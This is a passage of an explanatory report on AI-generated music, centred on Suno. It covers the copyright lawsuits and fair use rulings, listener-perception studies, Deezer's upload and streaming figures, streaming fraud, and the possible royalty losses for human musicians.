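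In June 2026 Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) expected a fair use ruling that summer, but none came. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that at the end of October Judge Saylor set a deadline of 22 June 2027 for motions on the question. A ruling is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027, and Suno wants the case over the 60,202 recordings to wait until then.

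It faces many other cases in the meantime. The publisher Round Hill Music is seeking damages that it says could exceed $1 billion and doesn't intend to settle. Rights societies in Denmark and Canada have also sued.

### What the German courts decided

On 31 July 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled largely in favour of GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, in its case against Suno. The case concerned six songs, including Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and Alphaville's "Forever Young".

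GEMA had an advantage over the record labels because it represents songwriters, and copyright in a composition covers imitation. An output with the tune of "Daddy Cool" can therefore infringe even if every sound in it is new. The law firm CMS reports that Suno argued such outputs resulted mainly from GEMA's own prompts. But the court found that fairly simple prompts had been enough to produce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*.

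The court also held that the model contained copies of the songs, whereas AI companies usually argue that a model holds only statistics. The judges compared the model to an MP3, which also discards much of the original sound but still plays a recognisable song, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a report from a journalists' union. The comparison is fair for songs that users can get the model to reproduce, but much weaker for the millions of recordings that nobody has managed to extract.

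More unusually, the German judges applied US law to the training, which had taken place in the US, and rejected Suno's fair use defence. They ordered Suno to stop using the six songs for training and to stop offering the model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. Suno said it was considering an appeal. The order may have had little practical effect, since Suno was about to retire its old models. A judge in Boston also doesn't have to follow the Munich court's reading of US law.

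GEMA won a related case against OpenAI in November 2025, but it concerned lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised, not generated music. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

### The suits over chatbots and Elvis Presley

In their report on the awards, Richwine and Ross mentioned suits by record labels against Anthropic and OpenAI, and one by the estate of Elvis Presley. These suits are easy to confuse with the cases against Suno.

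In August 2026, the publishing arms of Sony and Warner sued Anthropic, a company best known for its chatbot, over "tens of thousands" of songs, including "Hallelujah" (Hong, 2026, *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*). Publishers own compositions, not recordings, so the case is presumably mainly about copied lyrics. Monet's vocals don't depend on the outcome, but a ruling on fair use could influence the judges in the Suno and Udio cases. Warner's publishers sued Anthropic while Warner was about to launch a product with another AI company, which suggests that Warner objects to AI companies that haven't paid rather than to AI music itself.

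The Presley rights holders brought two suits, and Richwine and Ross didn't specify which one they meant. The rights holders first sued Anthropic. About two weeks later, on 6 November, they sued Suno, according to Schwarzkopp (2026) in *Elvis-Verwalter verklagen nun auch Suno*. The Suno case concerns a music generator, but the plaintiffs go beyond the labels' complaint about copying and also accuse Suno of exploiting Presley's name, image and likeness, as Henderson (2026) reported in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*.

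### Does competition defeat fair use?

US courts weigh four factors in a fair use case: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Suno copied whole recordings, and songs are creative works, so the second and third factors favour the labels. The dispute is mainly about the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market.

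Suno says that any copying happened in a back-end process the public never sees, and that its purpose was to make something new. On this view, the model learns from records much as a young singer does, and nobody owns the sound of a soul ballad. The labels answer that the new product is more music for the same listeners. In a joint brief in another AI case, the trade bodies for US labels and publishers wrote that AI songs displace human ones and "dilute royalty pools".

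The difficult question is what counts as harm to the market. If Suno gave users a copy of "Johnny B. Goode", it would plainly take a sale from the owners. Most Suno songs don't copy a particular record, but they might still take listeners from every record in the genre at once, a theory lawyers call market dilution.

Two federal judges in California disagreed about market dilution in June 2025, in cases that authors had brought over books. William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair. He likened the complaint about competing books to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many writers. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but took the argument seriously. He said that the authors lost because they had offered hardly any evidence of dilution, and that companies would often need permission to train on protected works.

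AI companies won on training in both cases, but the rulings help Suno's side less than people often claim. Neither ruling binds a court in Boston or New York, and neither case involved outputs that reproduced the authors' books. The Munich judges relied on this difference in outputs when they refused to follow the rulings, as JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* noted. Alsup also held that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not fair use, which is unhelpful to Suno, which took its audio from YouTube with a downloading tool.

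The labels got better news on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had built a search engine for court judgments. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 practice questions and answers to train the system, and based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for the legal database Westlaw. ROSS's users never saw the headnotes, only passages from the judgments, which anyone may copy. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the copying was still unfair because ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

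That helps the labels, because a company can lose on fair use even if its customers never receive the copied material. But the court stressed that ROSS's system was "not a generative AI" and created no new expression, and Suno will argue that its own system creates only new expression. The competition was also simpler in the ROSS case, because some law firms dropped Westlaw and subscribed to ROSS, while few people skip a Kehlani album because they have heard a Monet song. Lawyers expect to start arguing almost immediately over how far the ruling applies to other AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

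Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the decision as a disservice to fair use. The group mainly objects that the headnotes shouldn't have had copyright protection at all, since there are only so many ways to summarise a point of law. Soul ballads aren't limited in this way, so the objection does little to help Suno.

The market dilution argument probably fits music better than the cases it came from, because a music generator makes only music, while a chatbot trained on novels is mostly used for things other than writing novels. The labels can also cite Deezer, where fully AI-generated tracks now make up more than half of daily uploads, though many of those tracks have almost no audience. Chhabria's ruling suggests that the labels will need evidence that they lost money, not just evidence of how many AI tracks there are.

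The plaintiffs also argue that Suno harmed them by not buying a licence. The deals with Warner and BMG show that a market for such licences exists. But the argument is circular because it assumes Suno needed a licence, and nobody owes a fee for a use the law already allows. Both California judges rejected it in cases about books.

### What SZA found

SZA's objection to AI music became more specific in June 2026, when she tried a new tool that lets musicians search for their work in datasets linked to AI training. The tool listed 238 of her songs. "Jus checked and music AI has trained off 238 of my songs," she wrote on Instagram, according to Allen, adding that she was certain some of them were unreleased.

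Allen reported that developers of AI music systems had used the datasets, which contain millions of tracks, but did not name the tool or the people who compiled the datasets. This is a serious omission because music datasets differ greatly in what they contain. Some contain audio, while LAION-DISCO-12M, which a German non-profit released in 2024, contains links to 12 million tracks on YouTube. The Million Song Dataset, an older academic collection, contains measurements such as tempo and loudness but no recordings.

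To get from a listing to SZA's conclusion, several more things have to be true:

1. The developer obtained that dataset.
2. It had the audio, or followed the links and downloaded it.
3. It kept SZA's tracks when it filtered the collection.
4. It used them to train a model that it released, and not just in an experiment.

A listing is good evidence that developers could easily get her music, but it doesn't show that Suno or any other named product was trained on it. The figure of 238 is far more than the number of songs on her albums, so it probably counts some songs more than once. Remixes, guest appearances and repeated uploads would all add to the total, as would leaks, which could explain the unreleased songs.

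Her conclusion may still be right. Suno says it used essentially all the decent music files on the open internet, so it is unlikely to have missed one of the most popular singers in the US. The labels have much better evidence than a search tool can provide, because they found their recordings in Suno's own training data. SZA's label, RCA, belongs to Sony, so the list of 60,202 recordings may include some of hers.

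### Songs made before the licences

Jones released "How Was I Supposed to Know?" in August 2025, three months before Suno settled with Warner and 13 months before v6. She therefore used a model that Suno had trained without the major labels' permission.

That doesn't make Jones's record illegal, and a ruling against Suno wouldn't either. The labels are suing over what Suno copied during training. Jones would have a legal problem only if one of her songs were too similar to an existing composition. That can happen to any songwriter, but she is less likely to notice because she didn't write the tune. A ruling against Suno also wouldn't change the law on who owns a Suno recording.

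Her risks are mostly commercial. IFPI's chart rules require a "properly authorised and lawful" AI service, and a licence signed in 2026 may not cover a song from 2025. It is unclear how Believe would treat an older Suno song today, since it was blocking tracks from unlicensed generators in April but signed a deal with Suno in September. The labels have also begun to put pressure on distributors. In October Universal and Sony sued one of the largest, DistroKid, to establish the scale of the AI music it handles, according to a headline in Houghton (2026), *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*.

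Jones could run the same poem through v6, but she would probably get a different tune and singer from those on the song that won at the Mayan.

### Would a licence satisfy the musicians?

Training on licensed music addresses part of Blume's accusation, since a company that pays Warner for its catalogue isn't stealing from Warner. It is less certain that the musicians have been paid. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the people who played on them (Law360, *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*). Paying a label also doesn't address Kehlani's complaint about credit.

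A label may also be selling rights it doesn't own. The country singer Jason Isbell and 19 other plaintiffs argue in a proposed class action that a licence for recordings gives Suno no right to an artist's identity. They allege that v6 still responds to their names. Houghton reported that a prompt naming the late salsa bandleader Willie Colón produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. Suno replies that its current models turn an artist's name into a general description of the music. The judge refused to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had just filed a new complaint. The court hasn't yet considered whether they are right, although Houghton treated the refusal as a sign of the case's strength.

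For many musicians the harder problem is competition, and a licence may make that worse because it removes the legal threat that might have shut the software down and gives the labels a share of its success. *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026) described such deals as a way to turn AI companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers. A singer who loses a session to Suno gains nothing from such a deal unless her contract entitles her to part of the money.

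## Whether listeners can tell and whether human artists lose income

AI songs, licensed or not, can take income from human musicians only if people play them, or if someone who would have hired a musician uses Suno instead. News reports about listeners often mix up three questions: whether people can identify an AI song, whether they like one when they aren't told it's AI, and whether they think less of it once they know.

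### Identifying an AI song

The most quoted figure is that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music. It comes from an online survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries that Ipsos ran for the streaming service Deezer in October 2025. Deezer (2025) reported that participants heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and had to decide which were which. All three were rock, and the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

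The 97% apparently includes everyone who got at least one of the three clips wrong. Someone guessing at random would get all three right 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of participants did. At least one clip must have misled a lot of people, unless many of them answered "don't know". Perhaps Juicy Lucy sounded artificial. With only three clips in one genre, the survey is weak evidence about AI music in general.

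In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues ran a more careful test at a Brazilian university. They paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. They kept the answers of 308 listeners, who each judged four pairs. Two pairs were random, and the other two were made up of songs that software had rated as very similar.

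When listeners picked one song in a pair as AI-generated, they were right 53% of the time on random pairs, which is no better than chance. On similar pairs they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. This is probably because a metal song and a pop song differ in so many ways that listeners can't tell which differences matter, while an odd vocal is easier to notice when the songs are similar. People who had played an instrument for over ten years did better, as did people who already knew about music generators.

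Those percentages overstate how well listeners did, because they seem to leave out the 43% of answers that said both songs were AI, neither was, or the listener couldn't decide. All of those answers were wrong, and if they are counted, listeners got only about a third of the pairs right. The Suno songs also dated from February 2025 or earlier, and songs from newer models are probably harder to detect.

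Musical training may not help much either. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, asked 71 musically trained people whether melodies were by humans, by AI, or by both together. The link between their guesses and the true source was statistically significant but very small. However, the melodies were short and had no synthetic singing voice that could have revealed the use of AI.

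When an R&B station plays Monet between two ballads by human singers, its listeners hear something like Figueiredo's similar pairs, but most people listening in a car aren't trying to tell whether the singer is real.

### Liking it without a label

The evidence suggests that people who can't identify an AI song often don't dislike it. Figueiredo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which listeners generally preferred AI songs to songs with matching descriptions by independent artists. This is a weaker result than if listeners had preferred AI songs to those of a star such as SZA.

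Listeners' preferences also depend on the type of music. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 68.6% of the people who weren't told the source preferred the AI version of calm music, but only 39.2% preferred it for upbeat music. The group was small, apparently about 50 people. Of the 34 who preferred the calm AI music and guessed its source, 32 thought a human had composed it, which may be partly why they liked it.

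### What a label changes

Researchers can measure the effect of a label by playing everyone the same music and changing only the description. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) did this in *Perception of AI-Generated Music* with 178 people and 76 instrumentals, all generated by Suno or Stable Audio. Each person rated 18 pieces from one to five.

| What the researchers told the group | Average liking |
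|---|---|
| The music comes from film soundtracks | 3.18 |
| AI composed the music | 2.88 |
| Some pieces are by people and some by AI | 2.87 |

The group that believed it was hearing soundtracks liked the music more. The last row is the most worrying for human musicians, because suspecting that the music was AI-generated lowered ratings as much as being told so. Every piece in the experiment was AI-generated, so this doesn't prove that suspicion would hurt a human song. That seems quite possible, though, and it would mean that other artists lose some goodwill because of unlabelled AI songs.

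Stammer and colleagues concluded that the difference mostly reflected people's attitudes to AI, because it was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for those attitudes and other personal traits. This conclusion may understate the label's effect, since the adjusted difference was still 0.21 points, with a plausible range from just below zero to 0.43. The difference between generators was larger, with Suno's pieces scoring 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's.

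An AI label can also change what listeners imagine. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, asked people about the stories they imagined while listening. The same music prompted fewer and less engaging stories when the researchers attributed it to AI, even when a human had composed it. All 399 participants were in the US, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. The experiment measured imagination, and people who imagine less might still choose to listen.

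The effect of an AI label varies by genre. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review from August 2026, describes research in which a label did not consistently lower people's liking for electronic music, but did lower it for classical pieces that sounded human. The economists Jana Friedrichsen, Julia Schwarz and Michel Clement found something similar, and summarised three studies in ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026). In an experiment with electronic dance music, disclosure didn't lower the ratings. Music Business Worldwide reported that in a later experiment, disclosure reduced what people would pay for AI songs, mainly because pop listeners offered less.

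This evidence suggests that an AI label would hurt a soul ballad more than a dance track. But people who learn that Monet is synthetic may also learn that a real woman wrote the lyrics about her dead father. None of these experiments tested a label that credited a human lyricist, so they can't show whether that credit would win back some listeners.

### What people say and what they play

iHeart's memo announcing its "Guaranteed Human" policy reported that 90% of consumers wanted their media to come from real humans, although 70% used AI as a tool. "Media" covers newsreaders and podcasts as well as songs, so someone could agree without having any opinion about Monet. It is also an easy statement to agree with. iHeart has a commercial interest in the answer, since human presenters are one of the main things its stations have and a playlist doesn't.

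Deezer's surveys cover music specifically, but the company sells AI detection software and so has an interest in the results. In the second edition, published four days after the awards (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*), 80% of respondents wanted labels on AI music, including AI-assisted songs. The share who wanted fully AI-generated songs kept out of the main charts rose from 52% to 60%. In the US, only 37% called AI a valuable tool for making music, down 17 points in a year.

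Other answers were less negative. Among people who use streaming services, 61% said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, and 41% wanted to filter such songs out, down from 66% and 45% in 2025. Luminate measured a wider drop in interest. Its net figure, the share of people interested in AI music minus the share uninterested, fell from minus 13% to minus 20% during 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

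In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But when Deezer checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who had joined from other services in October, almost 57% had at least one such track.

The contrast is striking, but one track is a very low threshold. If just one saved song in a thousand were AI-generated, a person with 850 saved songs would have a 57% chance of having at least one. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that its detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human tracks, which could still mean a false alarm in nearly a tenth of libraries with 1,000 songs. The survey respondents and the new subscribers were also different people. The figures show that AI songs get into ordinary playlists unnoticed, but not that people play them much.

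Some listeners pay for AI songs, as they did when Monet topped a download chart. Downloads and streams are better evidence of demand than a poll, but they don't show whether people knew the singer was synthetic.

### Half the uploads and very little of the listening

Deezer has published the longest series of figures on how much AI music is uploaded and how much of it people play. The figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks.

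| Date of report | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of daily uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

The April row comes from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), and the October row from Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). The true number of songs with AI in them is higher because AI-assisted tracks are harder to detect, as Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, admitted in an interview in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026). Euronews' *Une étude révèle que près de 40 % de la musique sortie* (2026) gives another estimate, that almost 40% of the music released in July 2026 used AI. That is lower than Deezer's peak even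 though "used AI" is a broader description, so the two studies probably counted different sets of songs.

Fraud accounts for much of the small share of streams that fully AI-generated tracks receive. Fraudsters upload tracks, have bots play them and collect the royalties. AI makes this easier because they can spread the plays over thousands of cheaply made songs, which looks less suspicious than millions of plays for one unknown singer. Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If that rate still holds, plays of these tracks by real people make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

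A large share of uploads can go with a small share of listening because each upload counts once, however many people play it. New songs also compete with all the music people already love. Deezer attributes the small share of listening to leaving AI tracks out of its recommendations, which must reduce their audience. But the share was also tiny on Spotify before that service began leaving AI Personas out by default.

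*An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026), a study by computer scientists at the University of Chicago, matched Spotify's catalogue with Deezer's AI labels for about 41 million tracks released since January 2024. AI tracks rose from under 1% of weekly releases at the start of that period to more than 40% in early November 2025. Between January and May 2026, 92.7% of the AI tracks had fewer than 1,000 plays. So did 67.5% of human tracks, but humans had far more of the hits.

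People keep uploading songs that nobody plays because it costs so little. Wu and colleagues calculated that a Suno subscriber could make and distribute 6,000 tracks a year for $126, or about two cents each, so one track that earns $10 pays for nearly 500 others. By October 2025, the 2.7% of AI artists who released at least 30 tracks a month accounted for more than half of new AI tracks, and one of them had uploaded over 60,000.

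Listeners were also less loyal to AI artists. After a human artist's first big hit, plays per day for a typical later track were 16 times higher than for a typical earlier one, compared with five times higher for AI artists. Monet seems unusual in that her fans went on to play dozens of her other songs.

### How AI streams take money from the pool

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists pro rata, in proportion to their share of all streams. Each month, the service puts part of its income from subscriptions and advertising into a pool. If an artist's songs have 1% of the streams, they earn 1% of the pool. The amount per stream isn't fixed, so every extra stream of one artist's songs leaves slightly less for everyone else.

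Suppose a streaming service has a royalty pool of $4 million for a month with a billion streams, all of human music. Each thousand streams earns $4, so a singer with 500,000 streams brings in $2,000 before her label takes its share. Suppose AI tracks then make up 1% of all streams, and later 5%.

| | No AI streams | AI has 1% | AI has 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money left for human music | $4,000,000 | $3,960,000 | $3,800,000 |
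| Singer, if all human music loses equally | $2,000 | $1,980 | $1,900 |
| Singer, if her genre alone loses the streams | $2,000 | $1,900 | $1,500 |

The singer's loss in the second row is the same whether people play AI songs instead of human ones or in addition to them. If they play AI songs instead, she has fewer streams at the same rate. If they play both, she keeps her 500,000 streams, but each one earns less.

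The last row assumes that her genre had a fifth of all streams and that AI songs replaced only that genre. If AI songs took 5% of all streams, they would take a quarter of the genre's audience, and she would lose a quarter of her income. So even if the average loss is small, some musicians could lose a lot, such as gospel singers or people who make piano music for studying.

If a service detected 85% of the AI streams as fraudulent and removed them, as Deezer does, an AI share of 1% would cost the singer about $3 instead of $20. If the service failed to detect these bot streams, she would lose the full $20, although no listener had chosen an AI song over hers.

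Wu and colleagues estimated that AI tracks earned about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties in the first five months of 2026, or roughly $13.4 million. That share is lower than in the 1% case. Spotify pays nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year, which keeps most AI songs out of the royalty pool. At 0.3%, the singer in the example would lose $6 of her $2,000.

The estimate has weaknesses because the researchers had to treat all plays as equally valuable wherever the listener lived, and because Deezer's detector can miss a track if someone has compressed it or shifted its pitch. But the true share would have to be several times higher before most singers noticed.

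### A forecast for 2028

The best-known forecast of lost income comes from a 2024 study by the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, the international federation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers. According to Wendel's summary, the study put nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, at risk by 2028.

The figure is for money "at risk", but people who repeat it tend to present it as a prediction that the money will disappear. CISAC's members want AI companies to pay for licences, so an alarming figure is useful to them. Deezer, which took part in the study, quotes it in press releases about its measures against AI music. These interests don't make the forecast wrong, and there is now some evidence to compare it with.

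Human artists look very unlikely to lose 25% of their streaming royalties to AI music by 2028. AI's share of Spotify royalties would have to grow about 80-fold from its early 2026 level to reach 25%. Fast growth is possible, since AI's share of Deezer's streams at least doubled in the five months to April 2026. But most of those AI streams were fraudulent, and Deezer doesn't pay for fraudulent streams.

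CISAC's forecast covers more than streaming, though. Composers also earn money from music for adverts, corporate videos and shops, where the customer may want a short, cheerful track and not care who plays it. AI generators could replace composers there even if no AI songs reached Spotify. The forecast could therefore be far too high for one kind of income and about right for another.

### Singers, producers and session players

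TIME's *AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians. Can Tech Companies Stem the Tide?* (2026) describes a musician named Cork, who posted a snippet of a song that went viral. A stranger ran it through a music generator and released the result to collect the streams. Cork was amused at first, then impressed, then angry. He even wished he had written some of the new lyrics. This is a clearer harm than a slightly smaller share of a royalty pool, because the stranger was using Cork's own song to compete with him.

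Cases like this don't show how common the damage is, and opinion polls don't either. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 69% of people thought fully AI-generated music threatened musicians' livelihoods, but most of them have no way of knowing whether it does.

The closest thing to a measurement of lost income comes from illustration. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a website where illustrators post their work. Illustrators posted less after an AI image generator launched, and the drop was larger among those who drew characters from franchises that AI images had flooded, such as Pokémon. This makes competition from AI a more convincing explanation than a general loss of interest in the site. But a drop in posts isn't necessarily a drop in income, and fans may value a singer's voice and stage presence in a way that Pokémon fans don't value a particular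 illustrator.

The effects on musicians probably differ by job. Famous singers have little to fear from AI tracks that few people play. Session players and the singers who record demos for songwriters are more exposed, because their customers are professionals who need parts quickly. Many professional songwriters privately admit to using Suno, so some demo singers have probably lost bookings already. Streaming data would not show these losses, because the finished record still has a human star. Producers could lose work or benefit, because the software can replace them or make them faster.

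Most AI artists are also newcomers. Of the roughly 371,000 that Wu and colleagues found on Spotify, about 266,000 had never released a track without AI. Some, like Jones, couldn't have afforded a session singer. Others might have hired a musician they knew.

Records of bookings and fees from musicians' unions, studios and companies that supply background music, going back to before 2024, would help show whether human artists are losing income to AI. If work in demo singing and advertising music had fallen sharply while live work held steady, AI would be the likely cause.

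The second is an experiment that only a streaming service can run. The service would hide AI tracks from a random half of its users for a few months. If that half played more R&B by human singers than the other half did, the difference would show how many streams those singers had been losing to AI artists. Deezer is about to introduce a switch that removes fully AI-generated music from a user's search results, but it won't provide the same evidence, because the people who turn it on will mostly be those who already avoided AI songs.
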